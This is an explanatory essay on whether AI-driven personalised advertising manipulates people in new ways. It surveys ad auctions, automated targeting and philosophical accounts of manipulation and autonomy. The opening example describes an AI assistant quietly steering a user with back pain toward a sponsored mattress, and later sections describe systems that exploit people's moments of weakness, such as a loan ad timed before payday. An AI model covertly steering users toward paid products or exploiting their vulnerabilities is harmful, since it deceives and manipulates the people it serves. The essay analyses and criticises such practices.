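# Whether AI-driven personalised advertising manipulates people in ways earlier advertising did not

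## From broadcast advertising to profiles of individuals

Personalised advertising uses data about individuals to choose which adverts they see, when they see them or what the adverts contain. It grew with the commercial internet and now funds much of it, including the big search engines, social networks and video-sharing services. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists disagree about whether it can manipulate people in ways that older advertising could not. They disagree partly about facts, mainly how much more persuasive a message becomes when it is tailored to its reader, and partly about what "manipulate" means. A fair amount of the disagreement also comes from treating several separate changes in advertising as one.

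A firm might sell the same mattress in three ways. In 1985, it buys thirty seconds of television during the evening film. This is broadcast advertising, which shows the whole audience the same message without adapting it to individual viewers. Forty years later, a woman who has been searching for back stretches sees an ad for the mattress on Instagram at half past one in the morning, with a caption about lower-back pain. The platform's software chose that ad because her profile, the data the advertising system has stored or inferred about her, suggested she was likely to buy the mattress. In the third case, she asks an AI assistant why her back hurts when she wakes up. The assistant asks how old her mattress is, and when she says twelve years, it makes a sponsored recommendation for this mattress, whose maker has paid for it to be favoured. Advertising inside AI assistants became a commercial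 reality in 2026, though the ads need not be sponsored recommendations.

People often say that advertising has gone from passive to active, which covers three changes. Advertisers can now target individuals rather than audiences. A television advertisement was fixed once the firm delivered the film, but the message can now vary with the person and what she did last time. And when the advertising comes through an AI assistant, the buyer can reply and get an answer.

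These changes can happen separately. A catalogue addressed to a customer by name reaches an individual, but its contents are fixed. Contextual advertising adapts to the page, the hour or the weather without knowing who is reading, so someone reading a running blog on a wet Dutch afternoon sees waterproof shoes. A salesman in a bedding shop combines all three changes when he sizes up a customer, adjusts his pitch and answers her questions, and salesmen did this before any of these media existed. An objection to personalised advertising therefore has to specify which practice it concerns, since an assistant can put pressure on a customer using only the current conversation, while an ad in a feed can rely on a profile without any conversation.

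### What broadcast advertisers knew

"Passive" is also a poor description of the television spot. Anker (2020), in *Autonomy as license to operate*, uses "passive persuasion" for the slant that arises whenever anyone selects and presents information, as when a doctor sets out the treatment options and declines to recommend one. Advertising in any medium tries to get people to say yes, and Anker counts it as active persuasion.

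Broadcast advertisers also took an interest in psychology. John B. Watson, who helped found behaviourism (the study of people through their observable behaviour), became vice president of one of the largest advertising agencies. In the 1950s American firms paid for "motivation research", in which consultants such as Ernest Dichter interviewed shoppers at length to find associations they would not mention in a questionnaire. The journalist Vance Packard attacked the practice in a bestseller, *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957). The fear that advertisers know people better than people know themselves is therefore at least as old as television advertising.

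Broadcasters lacked knowledge of individual viewers. Zardiashvili (2024), in *Power and dignity*, a doctoral thesis on online behavioural advertising in the European Union, traces how advertisers acquired it. Mass production created a need to tell whole populations about goods, and for most of the twentieth century advertisers tried to reach as many people as they could, through the press, then radio from the 1920s and television from the 1950s. They could still target some groups, because magazines offered readers of a certain class, ethnicity or gender, and audience ratings gave the rough age and sex of a programme's viewers. From the 1970s cable channels and home video broke up the mass audience, and advertisers turned to direct marketing and customer databases.

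Supermarkets and other retailers pioneered the use of behaviour itself as data. The best-known case is Target, an American chain that made headlines in 2012. Target analysed the purchases of customers who had told it they were pregnant, turned the pattern into a "pregnancy prediction" score, and applied the score to customers who had told it nothing. It then posted booklets about nappies to those who matched. Target was already using most of the methods of later personalised advertising, including inferring what some people had kept private from what others had disclosed.

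Search engines made this sort of observation cheap and continuous. Google improved its results by recording things its rivals ignored, such as spelling, the order of searches and the time people spent on a page, and later used the same data to choose ads. Its founders had warned in an early paper that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". But investors wanted a profitable model, and behavioural advertising became the company's main source of revenue.

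### How an ad reaches one person

Profiling starts with collecting data about people. Zardiashvili's list of this data includes posts and likes, search and browsing history, location, and even cursor movements and keystrokes. Small files called cookies let companies track a browser from site to site, and phones and wearable devices add data from their sensors. Strycharz and Segijn (2025), in *Societal Consequences of Data-Driven Advertising*, use the word "dataveillance" for this collection, which is automatic and continuous and has no single purpose.

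Software uses these traces to infer things the person never stated, including demographic facts, interests ("surf enthusiast", "dog lover") and circumstances, such as an upcoming wedding anniversary. According to Strycharz and Segijn, a firm may also try to infer passing states, such as stress. An advertiser can also upload a list of its customers, and the platform then finds other people with similar data, known as a lookalike audience. All of these inferences are statistical, so a profile can be useful on average but wrong about a particular person.

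To set up a campaign on Facebook, an advertiser chooses a goal (such as purchases or website visits), the words and images, the kinds of people who should see them, and a budget and duration, according to *Discrimination through Image Selection by Job Advertisers on Facebook* (Nagaraj Rao and Korolova, 2023). The goal also affects who sees the ad. Meta's guide for developers, *Bidding overview*, explains that if an advertiser picks app installations as the goal, Meta delivers the ad to people who are more likely to install the app.

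Then comes the auction. Each time a space opens up in someone's feed, the delivery system, the platform's software that predicts responses and decides which ad each person sees, gathers the ads whose audience includes that person. It gives each a score and shows the one with the highest:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser would pay for one desired action. The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will take that action. The quality term draws on feedback, such as how often people hide the ad, and on signs of poor content, such as sensational language. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, note that Meta's machine learning controls every term in the formula, including the bid, since advertisers generally set a budget and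 let the platform bid for each user.

Suppose a furniture chain bids $20 for a purchase, the mattress maker bids $10, and their ads are of equal quality. The system predicts a 1% chance that the woman will buy from the chain and a 3% chance that she will buy the mattress. The chain's ad is therefore worth $0.20 ($20 × 0.01) and the mattress ad $0.30 ($10 × 0.03), so the mattress maker wins with half the bid. For her neighbour, the system predicts 2% for the chain and 1% for the mattress, so the ads are worth $0.40 and $0.10 and the chain wins. The bids and ads are the same in both auctions, but the outcome differs because the system makes different predictions from the two women's data.

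Advertisers also pay less to reach people who are more likely to act, whatever makes them likely to act. *Close Enough?* (2022), a study of how to measure the effects of advertising, describes Facebook's auction as a modified second-price auction, in which the winner pays only the minimum that would still have won. In the example, the mattress maker has to match $0.20, and at a 3% action rate it could do that with a bid of about $6.67 per purchase. If the woman were more likely to buy, at 4%, a bid of $5 would be enough.

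Other companies use similar rules. According to *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising* (2025), LinkedIn multiplies the bid per click by the predicted chance of a click, then by a thousand to get the value of a thousand showings. Google ranks ads by bids, campaign goals and a quality score, according to its *About the Display Network ad auction*. Newspapers and other sites without a platform's data sell their ad space through a chain of intermediaries, some acting for advertisers and some for publishers, which complete the sale almost as soon as the reader opens the page.

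Instagram tells its users that as more people view an ad, comment on it or go on to buy, its models get better at predicting the action rate and the quality score. The company also says these two terms help people see more relevant ads, which is fair to a point, because without them the highest bidder would always win. But the action rate predicts what someone will do, not why. A woman could have the same 3% chance of buying a mattress whether she needs one or tends to buy things late at night that she later regrets. The quality score catches some crude tricks, but nothing in the published formula measures whether she has a good reason to buy.

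### Who chooses the audience, and who writes the ad

In the early years of social media advertising, advertisers did much of the targeting by selecting age, place and interests, but the platform's delivery system determined which members of the target group saw the ad. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), an early study of this effect on Facebook, found that the image in an ad could skew its audience by gender and race even when the advertiser had chosen a neutral target group. Neither market effects nor users' own interactions with the ads explained the skew.

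Since then the platform has taken over more of the choice of who sees an ad. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) gives several reasons. Apple's privacy rules left Facebook with less direct access to user data. Legal settlements over discrimination in job and housing ads, and public pressure over political ones, led it to remove thousands of targeting categories from advertisers' menus between 2022 and 2024. Meta, Facebook's parent company, offered automated tools called Advantage+ in their place. An advertiser who uses the audience tool no longer has to describe the customer. The system works from users' past purchases and browsing, and from how similar people have responded to ads. When regulators and campaigners took sensitive labels away from advertisers, the platform continued to make predictions about individuals without those labels.

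PPC Land reports that during 2025 Meta made automation the default for campaigns aimed at sales, leads or app use, although advertisers can still switch to manual controls. By the second quarter of 2026, Advantage+, Meta's suite of automated advertising tools, was bringing in revenue at a rate of $75 billion a year, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*. That is nearly a third of the company's revenue, which totalled $60.8 billion for the quarter. Meta's prediction models have also grown. Meta (2025) introduced a single large model, GEM, to support its ad recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, and by August 2026 the company was training it on several thousand of the latest processors, at the scale of a large language model (Meta, 2026). MediaPost also describes a newer component in which language models assess the content of ads and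 the preferences of users to match the two.

Advertisers now also use generative AI to make the ads themselves. Meta (2024) counted more than a million advertisers who had used its generative tools to make over 15 million ads in a month. It estimated that businesses using image generation got 7% more conversions (purchases or other desired actions), though it was assessing its own product. The growth in use is less open to doubt. PPC Land reports that by mid-2026 more than 9 million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads. Reuters' *Meta aims to fully automate advertising with AI by 2026, WSJ reports* (2025) described a plan to automate advertising fully by the end of 2026, with the brand supplying a product image and a budget and the AI doing the rest.

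Writing many ads is different from writing one ad for one person. A generative tool can write fifty captions for the mattress, about price, delivery, back pain or sleeping next to someone who snores. The delivery system then predicts which caption will work on whom. The woman gets the one about back pain, though nobody wrote it with her in mind. She may find it hard to tell it from an ad written for her. Because the tool makes variants easy to produce, the system has more captions to choose from, which makes its predictions more valuable.

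### Persuasion, manipulation and autonomy

Whether any of this is manipulation depends on how the word is defined, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. Persuasion is easier to define. Here it means influencing someone by offering considerations that she can weigh for herself, such as that a mattress is firmer, costs $400 and can be returned within a month. Coercion works by threats or by taking options away. Manipulation falls somewhere between the two, and a workable definition is influence that gets around a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. The standard example is Iago, who plants a handkerchief so that Othello will believe his wife unfaithful. *Introduction and overview of chapters* (Jongepier and Klenk, 2022) uses this example to open a volume on online manipulation.

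Iago is a hard case for the view that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Othello draws a conclusion from what looks like evidence, so in one sense Iago manipulates him through his reasoning. Defenders of the "bypassing" account can reply that rigging the evidence is a way of getting around someone's judgement, but they then have to stretch "bypassing" to cover corrupted reasoning as well as skipped reasoning.

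Zardiashvili gives a rival account that emphasises concealment, treating manipulation as influence that is hidden, successful and intentional. On this view, Iago's influence is manipulative partly because Othello cannot see what Iago is doing, and the scheme would fail if he could. The account fits much online advertising, where people may know that they are looking at an ad but not why they were shown it. It fits less well with a relative who sighs and says not to worry about her, she'll spend Christmas alone, because this works even though everyone knows what she is doing. Jongepier and Klenk leave open whether manipulation has to be opaque or can happen openly.

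Other philosophers define manipulation by the manipulator's attitude. On the indifference account, a manipulator chooses whatever will produce the behaviour and does not care whether it gives the target a good reason. Honest persuaders do care, even when they also want the sale. In the same volume, Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen similarly argue that the design of commercial websites is cause for concern even when designers' intentions happen to match what users want, because designers are typically indifferent to users' aims. On the indifference account, manipulation requires neither secrecy nor a failure of reasoning. The account's weakness is its breadth, since plenty of ordinary advertising, including the smiling couple on television, may show just as little concern for the viewer's reasons.

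The accounts differ on what would make the ad in the woman's feed manipulative. If manipulation is hidden influence, the answer depends on whether she knows that her late-night searches brought the ad to her. If it is influence that bypasses reason, the answer depends on whether the caption tells her something useful about her back or works on her because she is tired. On the indifference account, it depends on how the ad was selected. The auction formula includes her predicted action but no term for her reasons, which seems to count against the platform.

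Much of the worry about manipulation concerns autonomy, a person's ability to form her own aims by her own reasoning and act on them. Anker describes two theories of autonomy. Under the coherence theory, people act autonomously when the desire that moves them fits their considered view of what they want. Someone who has resolved to eat well but gives in to a doughnut in a bakery window does not meet this condition. The other theory requires a person to respond to the reasons for and against what she does. Anker's example is a man who ignores his friends' warnings and takes out a payday loan at 1,500% a year to replace a phone that works well. If he fully endorses his wish for the phone, he acts autonomously under the coherence theory, but he has still failed to respond to good reasons. Anker combines the two theories, so an autonomous purchase must meet both conditions.

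Anker thinks autonomy requires only a fair chance to decide for oneself when faced with persuasive marketing, not shelter from it. Some critical scholars of marketing regard consumer autonomy as something of a fiction that makes an unequal market look like a set of free choices. Calling an advertisement manipulative also does not settle whether it is wrong, since Jongepier and Klenk point out that some manipulation may be harmless or even desirable.

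Zardiashvili's definition requires an intention, but automation makes it hard to say whose. The mattress maker asked for sales, engineers built a system to predict purchases, and the system matched a caption about back pain to a woman awake at half past one. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt, also in the volume that Jongepier and Klenk edited, argue that manipulation by systems built to maximise engagement can emerge from the whole arrangement without tracing back to any one person's intentions. Klenk holds that technology can manipulate people whether or not it intends anything, because on his account a person is manipulated when an injustice explains her state of mind in the right way. Anyone who insists on an intention will have to look for it in the decision to build a system that optimises for a response and to leave it running.

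## The case that personalised advertising is a new kind of manipulation

The difference view holds that personalisation makes advertising manipulative in a new way or to a new degree. Its main defenders are lawyers and philosophers of technology, who usually begin with what firms can learn about individual buyers. *Digital Market Manipulation* (Calo, 2014) builds on the work of two other American legal scholars, Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who in 1999 used "market manipulation" to describe how firms profit from people's predictable departures from rational choice. For example, a shop charges $9.99 because customers read the price as closer to $9 than to $10. Hanson and Kysar expected competition to spread such practices, since a firm that declined to exploit a bias would lose business to one that did.

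Calo admits that the effects stayed small, since a customer might only pay a little extra or buy something on impulse. The $9.99 price is also the same for everyone, including customers who always round up. Calo argues that digital commerce would remove this limit, because a firm could learn how each customer departs from rational choice and act on it.

### What a firm can learn from its records

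People increasingly shop through devices and software that somebody else designed. The seller can therefore record what a customer looked at, how long she stayed and what she almost bought. It can also design everything she sees while she decides, change it for her alone, and choose when to approach her. The US Federal Trade Commission introduced a cooling-off period for doorstep sales in 1972, partly because a buyer approached at home doesn't choose when or how to enter the market. Calo writes that "an offer is always an algorithm away" now that people carry phones everywhere.

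Behavioural economists have usually discovered biases one at a time, by guessing at one and testing it in an experiment, and after decades of work they had several dozen. A firm could instead work backwards from its sales records. Calo thinks it could model each customer's usual behaviour, pick out the occasions when she did something unusual that made the firm money, and note the circumstances. When those circumstances recurred, it would make her an offer. If people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, the firm can use that pattern without knowing why it occurs. Calo thinks this method is simpler than modelling a rational customer and searching for departures, which he doubts is feasible because a risky investment may be sensible for a young person and foolish for someone about to retire.

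Such a record would be an irrationality profile, which shows the biases a person is most prone to, and when. A firm could extend it through what Calo calls "disclosure ratcheting", which means using people's biases to get them to reveal more about themselves. In experiments, people were more willing to answer a personal question if the computer first gave a fact about itself, such as the year it was made. A firm's software could say that it tends to be optimistic and ask a customer whether she is too. Her answer would help the firm guess whether she underestimates risks.

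The firm could then vary the pitch as well as the product. Calo calls this means-based targeting. He cites research by Maurits Kaptein and others on "persuasion profiling", in which software works out what sort of appeal moves each person. Someone who follows the crowd would read that a toothpaste is a best seller, while someone who worries about missing out would read that supplies are limited.

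Calo was partly forecasting. He acknowledged that digital advertising in 2014 was still mainly about finding the people most likely to want a product. His evidence that firms were exploiting individual biases was thin: a patent application, some researchers who had gone to work for companies that depend on advertising revenue, and a trade in lists of gullible customers. Delivery systems that match captions to people have since come closer to what he described, because they choose an appeal as well as a product. But a caption can persuade someone without exploiting a bias, so the spread of these systems doesn't by itself confirm his forecast.

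Good salesmen have always adapted to their customers, and firms had systematic ways of reaching millions of people long before 2014. Calo accepts both points but thinks combining the two is new, and he calls the combination the "systemization of the personal". A salesman can notice the brand of a customer's watch, but he can't rebuild the shop around her or change his own face to win her trust.

Consumer protection gives special care to vulnerable groups such as children and the elderly. Calo defines a vulnerable consumer as someone who will not act in her own interest, which means vulnerability varies with the situation. A person who is competent nearly all the time may be vulnerable for ten minutes at the end of a long day, when a source she trusts tells her that stocks are running out. A firm that can find or create those ten minutes does not need to look for members of a vulnerable group,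 so the distinction between ordinary and vulnerable consumers becomes harder to maintain. Calo's own illustration relies on the theory that each decision uses up willpower, and large replication studies have since found little or no such effect. His argument can still hold, because it requires only that people's judgement varies in some predictable way.

Calo accepts some tailoring, such as a website that enlarges its text for someone with poor eyesight. He wants courts and regulators to step in only where the firm's interests clearly diverge from the customer's, as when a florist raises the price because it knows the buyer has just had a fight with her spouse. Most advertising is harder to classify. The mattress maker and the woman with the sore back both gain if she needs a mattress, and their interests diverge only if she doesn't need one or if a cheaper one would do.

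### A setting that changes with the person

Calo concentrates on what firms know, while Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, is more concerned with the setting in which people choose. A nudge, as popularised by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, is a feature of that setting that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria that puts the fruit in front of the cake is nudging its customers. Yeung's example of a fixed nudge is a speed hump, which slows an ambulance as much as a reckless driver. She contrasts it with Google Maps, where drivers can ignore a suggested turn and the software then suggests a new route from their current location.

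Yeung calls this second sort of influence a hypernudge. It involves continuous feedback in three directions, which the mattress campaign can illustrate. If the woman scrolls past the caption about back pain, the system can try one about price. Her response also goes into the company's records, and the company may use it later in a different campaign. The responses of thousands of other people also change the prediction about her, even if she has done nothing new.

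The comparison with Google Maps is too favourable to advertising in one respect. Google Maps helps drivers reach a destination they have chosen, whereas an advertising system uses feedback to steer customers towards the advertiser's goal, usually a sale. Yeung is worried about commercial cases like this, in which the designer of the setting has its own preferred outcome.

She adds that people can't see how the influence on them works, because it depends on complex machine-learning models that trade secrecy usually protects from outside scrutiny. A single change by Facebook can also affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects a car or two at a time. In one notorious experiment, Facebook altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether other people's emotions would affect what they posted, and it treated their acceptance of its terms of service as consent.

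Yeung does not think that consent of this kind answers the objection. She cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one encounters would take 244 hours a year. Nor does agreeing to the use of one's data mean agreeing to be deceived. Yeung imagines a cafeteria manager who puts up a sign explaining that he has displayed the healthy food more prominently so that customers will choose it. The sign would remove the concealment, but it would probably also weaken the nudge. She quotes the philosopher Luc Bovens, who thought that such techniques "work best in the dark".

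Bovens's remark suggests a rough test for advertisements. If telling people why they were shown an ad would ruin it, the ad works partly by concealing that reason. The mattress ad would probably be almost as effective if it carried the line "You searched for back stretches," but it might be much less effective with the line "You tend to buy things at this hour and regret them."

### Hidden influence and weak points

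Concealment is central to the best-known philosophical version of the view that personalised advertising manipulates people in a new way. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. Persuasion and coercion are both open, they argue, and people subject to either usually know it. Someone who discovers that she has been manipulated feels that another person has been controlling her.

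On this account, an influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by thinking about why she acted. Sunstein objects that this is too vague, because nobody knows everything that affects a decision. Must a government that puts pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets also explain the psychology of disgust? The three philosophers reply in their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), that people manage with reliable assumptions. A smoker can guess roughly who put the picture there and why. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for it to turn smokers into drinkers, his assumption would be false and the influence would be covert.

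This is a good reply, but it makes covertness depend on what people assume, and their assumptions change. Television viewers could assume that an advertiser had paid to reach a large audience. An Instagram user today may well assume that the ads reflect what she has looked at online. She would then expect the mattress ad if the system had picked it because of her searches, but she probably wouldn't expect the system to pick an ad because she was tired.

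The weaknesses the definition refers to include biases that most people share, such as anchoring (judging a price against whatever number came first), one person's particular fears and desires, and material circumstances such as debt. Exploiting these weaknesses is different from addressing them. Susser and colleagues see nothing manipulative in a doctor who advertises his contact details on a health website, but they would object to a psychiatrist whose ads reached people with suspected depression at the hours when they felt worst.

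Susser and colleagues, like Zardiashvili, count influence as manipulation only if it is intentional and succeeds. They require intention because people expect accidents and natural causes to affect them unnoticed, but don't expect other people to meddle secretly in their decisions. Since outsiders can seldom tell whether an ad changed someone's decision, Susser and colleagues mostly discuss "manipulative practices", which a reasonable person would expect to result in manipulation.

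They give three reasons why digital media lend themselves to such practices:

- **Surveillance exposes weaknesses.** In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about the company's ability to detect when teenagers felt "stressed", "useless" or "a failure". Facebook denied offering this as a way to target ads. Susser and colleagues consider the practice in the document manipulative beyond doubt, and leave open only whether Facebook engaged in it.
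- **Platforms can act on what surveillance exposes.** A roadside billboard has to wait for someone to drive past. A phone can deliver a message at the moment when its owner is most likely to give in, and the message can differ from the one her neighbour gets.
- **People stop noticing familiar technology.** They look through a phone much as they look through a pair of glasses, and attend to the pictures and messages on it. The arrangement of what they see escapes their attention.

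The first two reasons are stronger than the last. An ad has to attract some attention to work, so someone can forget about the phone and still notice the ad. But they may never wonder why it came at that moment, which is the kind of ignorance the definition requires.

Susser and colleagues also disagree with Calo about the harm. They think manipulation damages autonomy by interfering with a person's ability to deliberate and by leading her to act for reasons she hasn't endorsed as her own. The damage is to how she decides, so it occurs even when she ends up better off. If an app secretly manipulates someone into eating well, she is healthier but no longer understands her own behaviour. The app would pass Calo's test, because its interests and hers coincide. Susser and colleagues accept that a benefit can sometimes justify manipulation, but they would still count the loss of autonomy as a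 harm.

### Acting on a model of the person

A related argument is that people can't correct what an advertising system infers about them. The system selects ads for the woman who can't sleep based on an inferred profile of her. If a salesman in a bedding shop assumes she has money to spare, she can tell him that she lost her job in March. She can't correct the advertising system because she doesn't know what it has inferred. Platforms let users adjust some of their ad settings, but a list of interests doesn't reveal predictions, such as a 3% chance that she will buy.

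The reconstruction may also contain things she doesn't know about herself. Susser and colleagues point out that patterns across a population can reveal weaknesses that the individuals in it cannot see. She may not know, for example, that people with her habits tend to overspend in the week after a bad night's sleep. Even if she is generally suspicious of advertising, she can't guard against a weakness she has never noticed.

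Feedback then makes the profile harder to separate from the person. Yeung describes how Facebook's feed shows more photographs to people who click on photographs and fewer to those who don't. Their later clicks depend partly on what the system chose to show them. If the system shows the woman most of its shopping ads at night, most of her purchases through ads will happen at night, and the data will seem to confirm that she is a night-time shopper. Yeung draws on scholars of surveillance who argue that such loops help shape the people being tracked, by affecting what they can do and see.

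The argument about reconstruction doesn't require an accurate profile. A person may reasonably resent a false picture of herself that determines what she sees and that she can't dispute. But a false profile is of little use for manipulation, since a system can hardly exploit a weakness that its target doesn't have. Evidence that profiles are often inaccurate would therefore strengthen the complaint about the power to define people and weaken the complaint about the power to exploit them.

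### From knowing preferences to changing them

The legal scholar Federico Galli argues in *AI and consumer manipulation* (2020) that the "qualitative" change from older advertising comes from systems that experiment on customers and learn from the results. Firms also know more about people's moods and personalities than they used to, and can use this knowledge to sell, but in his view this better prediction raises the risk of manipulation only "quantitatively".

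These systems often use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring a reward chosen by the firm, such as a click. The software uses what it has recorded about a customer to choose an ad, registers whether she clicks, adjusts its estimates and tries again. It can vary the wording, layout, price or hour. Such experiments can reveal causes where ordinary data analysis finds only correlations. For example, a firm's records may show that people who are awake at 1:30 a.m. buy more mattresses. To find out whether an ad at that hour makes anyone buy, the firm can show the ad to similar people at different hours.

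In a short article published a year earlier, Galli described the change as a shift from "Know Your Customer" to "Make Them Click". He wrote that personalisation alone does not change the nature of marketing, since the firm is still trying to discover preferences the customer already has. But he thinks that once software experiments on her continuously, the firm uses the algorithm to engineer her preferences.

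Galli is right about the method, but it doesn't follow that the software engineers preferences. Suppose the woman ignores four captions and clicks on the fifth. The system may have given her a new desire or found the words for one she already had, and we can't tell which from a record of clicks. Galli also imagines the software adjusting the ad until the customer clicks, but plenty of people never will. His argument does establish that if the software's only goal is a click, it will discover a preference or create one, whichever brings the click sooner.

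### The argument in steps

Together, these writers' claims form an argument with seven premises. Some are about what manipulation means and why it is bad, and no experiment could settle them. The others are about what advertising systems and their audiences do.

1. *Conceptual:* Someone manipulates a person by intentionally influencing her decision in a way that is hidden from her and exploits a weakness in how she decides.
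2. *Conceptual:* Manipulation damages her autonomy, even if she is happy with the result.
3. *Empirical:* Advertising systems can infer from a person's data how and when she is likely to decide badly.
4. *Empirical:* Firms use these systems to choose ads, wording and timing that exploit such weaknesses, and this changes what people do.
5. *Empirical:* People usually don't know that this is happening and couldn't easily find out.
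6. *Empirical:* Generic advertising can exploit only the weaknesses that many people share, so it does so less often or less effectively.

These premises imply that personalised advertising manipulates people more than generic advertising does. The claim that it is a different kind of manipulation requires another premise.

7. *Conceptual:* Exploiting a weakness that a system has found in one person, through a model she can't inspect, is a different wrong from exploiting a weakness common to a whole audience.

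Defenders of the difference view disagree about this last step. Susser and colleagues hold that hiddenness is the only strictly necessary condition of manipulation, and they call targeting an "exacerbating condition". By their definition, a television ad that worked in some hidden way would already be manipulative, and targeting would make it worse. They also suggest that manipulation may come in degrees, and that online advertising aggravates tendencies found in other advertising. Calo claims that the systemisation of the personal is different in kind, but adds as a fallback that it may simply feel different enough to justify intervention. Galli claims a difference in kind only for continuous experiment.

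All of them have a good case that the mechanism is new, but a new mechanism can do the same wrong as an old one. A burglar who defeats an electronic lock commits the same offence as one who breaks a window. Defenders of the parity view, who hold that personalised and generic advertising threaten autonomy equally, reject the seventh premise and doubt the sixth. Even if personalised advertising differs from earlier advertising only in degree, a large enough difference could justify new rules.

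### A loan ad before payday

Susser and colleagues mention banks that might aim high-interest loans at the financially desperate. Suppose a man gets his wages on the 28th of each month. On the 24th he checks his bank balance four times and searches for what happens when rent is late. That evening he sees an ad in his feed for a $300 loan, available within ten minutes at an annual rate of 1,500%.

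The system can time a loan ad to the man's financial trouble even if nobody told it to look for desperate people and it has no variable for financial stress. Suppose the lender bids $40 for each completed loan, and the best rival ad is worth $0.50 and equal in quality. In the week after payday, the system predicts a 0.5% chance that the man will borrow, so the loan ad is worth $0.20 and loses the auction. On the 24th, the prediction rises to 2%, so the ad is worth $0.80 and wins.

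As with the mattress ad, it is hard to say who intended this. In a similar example in *Online Manipulation*, a ride-hailing company chooses to message drivers when their bills fall due. The lender here asked only for borrowers, and *Manipulation by algorithms*, a study of European law, warns that models may optimise for consumers' weaknesses whether or not their users intend it. But a lender that sees its loans cluster in the last week of the month and carries on has arguably come to intend the result.

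It also isn't obvious that the ad exploits a weakness. A man who can't pay his rent has a good reason to want $300, and an ad that reaches him when he needs the money might just be relevant. It depends on whether stress impairs his judgement, for instance by making him overlook the cost. One way to test this would be to show similar people the same offer with the total repayment in large type. If most of them still took it, the ad would be serving a need, but if most turned it down, the original ad had relied on people overlooking the cost.

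The ad's influence is at least partly hidden, because the man can see that a lender wants his business but may not realise that the ad appeared because of his searches and his visits to the bank's website. Calo would also ask whether the lender gains at the man's expense, and at 1,500% a year it very probably does. Calo would have little objection if a credit union had offered the man a cheap loan at the same moment. Susser and colleagues would still object if the credit union had secretly used his panic to get his signature.

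Lenders could do something similar before they had profiles. A lender could buy television time in the last week of every month, when many viewers are short of money, and a frightened viewer might borrow for the same bad reasons. But that ad would also reach people with savings, and it would miss a man whose crisis came on the 9th. If a personalised system really can pick out such moments, and the timing makes him more likely to borrow, it is more dangerous to him than the television campaign. It is less clear that it wrongs him in a different way from how the television ad wrongs a viewer who borrows in a panic on the 24th.

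## The case that personalised and generic advertising are morally alike

On the parity view, a lender who reaches a desperate man with a personalised ad on his phone wrongs him no more than one who reaches him with a generic ad on television. Supporters can point out that critics accused advertisers of manipulation long before advertisers could profile individuals, using arguments that didn't depend on personal data.

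### The charge before profiling

In *The Dependence Effect*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that advertising's central function is to create desires. Economists justified producing more goods by pointing to the wants they would satisfy. Galbraith thought this justification failed if production also created the wants, whether passively, as people envied their neighbours' purchases, or actively, through advertising. He compared the justification's defenders to a man who collects money for hospital beds without noticing that the town doctor is knocking down pedestrians to keep the beds full.

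Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that a want can be important even if other people created it. People are perhaps born wanting only food, shelter and sex, and learn to want nearly everything else. Nobody would want to read Jane Austen if nobody wrote novels, but that doesn't make literature worthless. Hayek also argued that no producer could determine what a particular consumer wants, because other producers and the people around her influence her too. He conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could do this.

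Defenders of the difference view think firms are now acquiring some of this power over particular consumers, but firms are still far from having it. The woman with the sore back had a 3% chance of buying the mattress, and other advertisers were bidding for her attention in the same auction.

Arrington (1982) argued in *Advertising and Behavior Control* that puffery (exaggerated or suggestive claims), constant repetition and even subliminal messages do not usually violate autonomy. He relied on a version of the coherence theory of autonomy that Anker describes. An advertisement for Grecian Formula 16, a hair colouring, might make a man want to look younger, but the desire is his own if he is happy to have it. Arrington disowned his desire for a steak sauce whose commercials he hated, and he accepted that advertising had violated his autonomy in that case. He thought such cases were exceptional,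 because people usually buy the same products again without regret.

Arrington also proposed three conditions for controlling someone's behaviour. The controller must intend the person to act in a certain way, that intention must bring the act about, and the controller must intend to ensure that everything necessary for the act is in place. He thought advertisers generally fail to meet the last condition, since they rely on desires that customers already have, such as a desire for adventure. He was less sure about the first, because if Mazda expects a certain segment of the public to buy its sports car, it is unclear whether it intends any particular member of that segment to buy one.

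By Arrington's conditions, the mattress maker doesn't control the woman who sees its ad, even though the delivery system selects her individually, using her own data. A 3% prediction hardly amounts to a belief that she will buy. The company is still advertising on the chance of a sale, as Mazda was, and it still relies on her wish for a better night's sleep.

In *Persuasive advertising, autonomy, and the creation of desire*, Crisp (1987) objected that Arrington's standards were too low. Many people have a desire about their own desires, which is that nobody should manipulate them without their knowledge and for no good reason. Suppose an advertisement links hair colouring with a man's unconscious desire for power. He may be pleased with his purchase, but he couldn't honestly offer that link as a good reason for it. Crisp therefore defined control as causing someone to act for reasons that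 she could not accept as good ones. Someone who reads about a clothes sale and buys a jacket because she likes its colour and cut still acts autonomously.

Crisp concluded in 1987 that all persuasive advertising, as opposed to informative advertising, overrides autonomy. The advertising in his examples would have worked on a mass audience, and his argument doesn't depend on the advertiser knowing anything about the individual. If he is right, television advertisers were already manipulating people when he wrote.

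### Whether people would accept the process

Crisp did allow that people sometimes accept manipulation for a good reason. An actor, for example, works on the audience's feelings through body language they don't consciously notice, but that is what the audience came for. In *Autonomy and Manipulation*, Aylsworth (2020) turns this idea into a general test, using the philosopher John Christman's account of autonomy. Under this test, a desire is autonomous if the person didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention to it. Nothing may have inhibited her reflection, and it must be minimally rational and free of self-deception.

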